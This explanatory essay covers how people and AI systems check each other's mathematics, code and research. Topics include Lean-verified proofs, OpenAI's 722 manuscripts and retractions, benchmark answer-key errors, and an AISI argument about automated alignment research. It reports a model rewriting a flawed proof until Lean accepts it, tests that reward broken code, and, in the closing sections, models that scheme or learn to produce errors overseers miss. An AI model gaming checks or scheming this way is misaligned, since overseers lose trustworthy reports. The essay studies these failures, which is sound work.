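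Humans and AI divided the work in the same way in a recent physics case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. There is also a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand".

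If the physicists read the formal statement correctly, they have certified a result whose proof they might not have been able to check themselves, which is what theorists of debate hoped a weak judge could do. But the physicists, whom OpenAI chose, could all have misread the statement in the same way. The day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised companies against picking in advance who sees a result first. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the panel warned of unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection, and asked companies to put results in repositories they do not control.

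### When the checked proof is not the written one

People usually learn from the written proof, so they may assume that Lean has checked it as well as the formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* where this is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the claim even though the written proof was still wrong.

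Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the way such systems revise their Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't check whether the code follows the original reasoning, and if the original proof is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, about equations for fluid flow. The paper bounds a certain function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean code uses five, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not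 add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

The researchers told the same model, GPT-6 Astra, which passages worried them, and in about three minutes each time it listed the discrepancies with page and line numbers. Since the researchers had already said what they suspected, the model's agreement is weak evidence, but the line numbers are much more useful because a person can look them up. Even so, the researchers describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

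They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often good translators make mistakes, but it does rule out a program that could certify every translation, so fallible readers will still have to check some of them.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Far more people have examined this release than could have joined any experiment, but they saw only a selection. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 groups are therefore about 9% of the attempts, and outsiders can't see how many of the others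 ended in a convincing but false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems.

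Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this figure includes only problems noticed in the first day, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge.

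The withdrawals may be a good example of people correcting a machine, but it is unclear whether people found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites *Scientific American* for the view that outside experts did. The audit and the outside experts could also have found it separately. An internal audit might have relied largely on AI systems, in which case the correction would have come mainly from machines.

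Experts who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed success. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field of number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that just one had been verified in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about a high-profile result, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That answer doesn't show the result is wrong unless someone can confirm a specific error.

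People can correct a proof only if they can follow it, so the unreadable papers limit what human review can add. In addition, 722 manuscripts at once are too many for the few experts in each subject. Formalisation spares these experts from checking the steps, but they must still judge whether a result is new and whether the paper properly credits earlier work. In August, OpenAI had published ten results from its model Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI called the ten a selection in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. He gives the cost of each solution as under $2,000 (Willison, 2026).

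### Errors found in both directions

The clearest cases of machines correcting people come from formalising published mathematics. Axiom Math, a start-up, used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, while doing so, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The count is Axiom's own, but independent experts told the magazine that they were satisfied with its formalisations. The papers had been in print for years. A human reader who skims a step because it looks right will probably skim it again, whereas the proof assistant Lean checks every step.

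People have corrected machines' formalisations too. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result contained many errors, according to Quanta Magazine. By September, Anthropic had used many AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalisation had worked. So the amount of checking people need to do may be falling quickly. But people still decided which formalisations to trust by reading them, because code that compiles can still define something wrongly.

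Without Lean, verification by other models has been less dependable. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. The process included exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT, partly to verify the proofs. After feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right. But according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, an attempt that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Outside experts caught the error, which the company and its models had missed.

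Zheng and colleagues try to build criticism into their *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which runs several lines of work in parallel while a mathematician directs it. Programmed constraints and rounds of adversarial review are meant to stop the system from taking a shortcut when it can't solve a problem. The early results describe how practising mathematicians used it to reach insights they could verify. Such accounts can show that the arrangement sometimes works. Researchers would have to give similar problems to mathematicians without the system, and to the system without mathematicians or without the reviews, to find out how much the mathematicians and the reviews contribute.

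### Correcting the answer key

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that developers use to measure models. It serves as an outside check, but the people who write the answers make mistakes. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

The figure shows how unreliable an expert-written benchmark can be. It alone doesn't show that AI systems corrected the experts, because human reviewers could have found the errors by rereading the problems. It would be mutual correction if models' answers had led the reviewers to recheck the answer key. If five models all give the same 12-digit number and the key gives another, a reviewer should recheck the key, because models with independent errors would be very unlikely to agree on the same wrong number. But models share enough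 errors that she shouldn't simply accept their answer.

An audit of coding tests comes closer to mutual correction. In February 2026, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in which models fix real software bugs and a program tests each fix. It audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The models had not reported any errors, but the auditors used the models' failures to choose which problems to check.

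The audit chose problems that models repeatedly failed, so it could find tests that wrongly reject good fixes but not tests that wrongly accept bad ones, since models pass those. Accepting bad fixes does more damage in training, because it rewards code that doesn't work, as the two simple tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. An audit that also drew problems at random from those that models usually solve could find both faults. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since tests that reject good fixes lower its models' scores.

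### What merge and revert rates can reveal

Most software can't be checked against a known correct answer. Programmers instead review each other's proposed changes and merge the ones they approve into the main program. If a change later causes trouble, they may revert it. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the output of 802 developers had doubled, while the proportion of changes that colleagues merged and the proportion that they later reverted stayed flat.

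This is encouraging, since a lot of obviously bad code would have lowered the first rate or raised the second. But if output doubles and the revert rate stays flat, about twice as many changes are reverted. The revert rate also reflects only the errors that somebody noticed. The invented figures below show how very different situations could produce the same rate.

| | Before | After, same quality | After, worse code and weaker checking |
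|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious defect | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Defective changes reverted | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Defects left in the program | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last column, the share of changes with a serious defect has doubled and the share of defects that people catch has halved, so the revert rate is unchanged. Checking could plausibly weaken, because reviewers with twice as many changes have half as much time for each unless they work longer or get help. The merge rate can't rule this out either, since a hurried reviewer may approve code that a careful one would send back. The revert rate can also miss defects because some, such as security holes, can stay hidden for years, and programmers may fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it.

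To tell the last two columns apart, a company could have engineers closely examine a random sample of merged changes, without knowing which ones an AI had written, and do the same with old changes for comparison. Because the samples would be random, the audit would estimate how many errors normal review misses, apart from those that even careful engineers overlook.

### Research without a quick test

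Reviewers miss errors even in a paper's references, which are easy to check. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical articles for references to papers that don't exist. One article in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to a summary on the page of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Language models are known to invent references, and the sharpest rise came as AI writing tools spread, though the timing does not prove that AI caused it.

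The great majority of articles had no invented references, but the ones that did appear had passed through authors, reviewers and editors, even though a reviewer can look up a reference in a minute. Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, so AI systems can help find this kind of error as well as produce it. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim made about it is far harder than searching for its title.

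Checking whether a whole study answers its question is harder still. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, worked on questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, which can be checked by running the code, but fell short on the work that needs judgement, and the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. These researchers also had their own answers to the same questions and might have been hard on a different approach. A blind comparison with other human researchers' work could test this.

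Agents do research more easily when the results can be scored. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have worked on Burns and colleagues' problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Their score is the share of the performance gap recovered, and anyone who has the correct answers to the test questions can calculate it and independently check whether a method raised it. This check isn't possible when the method is used for its intended purpose, supervising models on questions where nobody has the answers.

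### The case against trusting automated alignment research

A team at AISI argued in 2026 that this difference could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next generation is safe to use. Each stage must produce an overall probability that the new model is not scheming, that is, covertly pursuing its own objective.

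It would be reckless to test whether a model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the real model. The AISI team thinks people make systematic errors in such judgements. Agents trained on people's approval would then learn to produce errors that people don't notice. Agents might also make mistakes that no human would, or produce more research than anyone can review.

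The team describes how to combine many studies. Suppose a company initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It runs ten studies, each of which a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model has about a one-in-1,000 chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe.

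Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it's false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes every study. The chance that a model with ten passes is unsafe is now about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Passing another hundred studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%. Each study could be free of mistakes on its own terms, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. The three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts are a small example of such dependence, since the same wrong sign led to all three withdrawals.

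The team considers debate and decomposition as remedies but doubts that existing versions are enough. Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgement, and most procedures have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

The AISI team accepts that human researchers share assumptions too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Researchers often recover from such mistakes because later results expose them. The journal *Science* recently attached an expression of concern to the 2024 study on conspiracy beliefs by Costello and colleagues, after the researchers themselves found inconsistencies in their data. They say a new analysis supports the findings. The AISI team worries that alignment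 research may not get a second chance, because the result that exposes an error could be a disaster caused by the model.

The best reply is that a safety assessment can be tested even though it can be wrong. Developers can build models with known flaws, hide the flaws from the agents and the reviewers, and count how often they together judge a flawed model safe. Developers can also have one team plant errors in a collection of studies while another looks for them, as the AISI team recommends, or ask the agents to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. People have never tested their own research methods nearly as thoroughly, partly because it would take years of expert time, whereas agents can repeat a project hundreds of times. If such tests showed that people and agents together missed fewer flaws than people alone, refusing the agents' help would make the assessment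 worse.

This reply answers the claim that automated research must be less trustworthy than human research. It also makes shared assumptions less of a problem, because developers can plant a flaw that violates one and see whether anyone notices. But they can plant only flaws they have thought of, in models they can build. If everyone involved overlooks the same possibility, nobody tests for it, and the process still scores well. Results on planted flaws would transfer to a more capable model only if its real flaws resembled the planted ones, and that is the kind of judgement that the team thinks people and agents may get wrong together.
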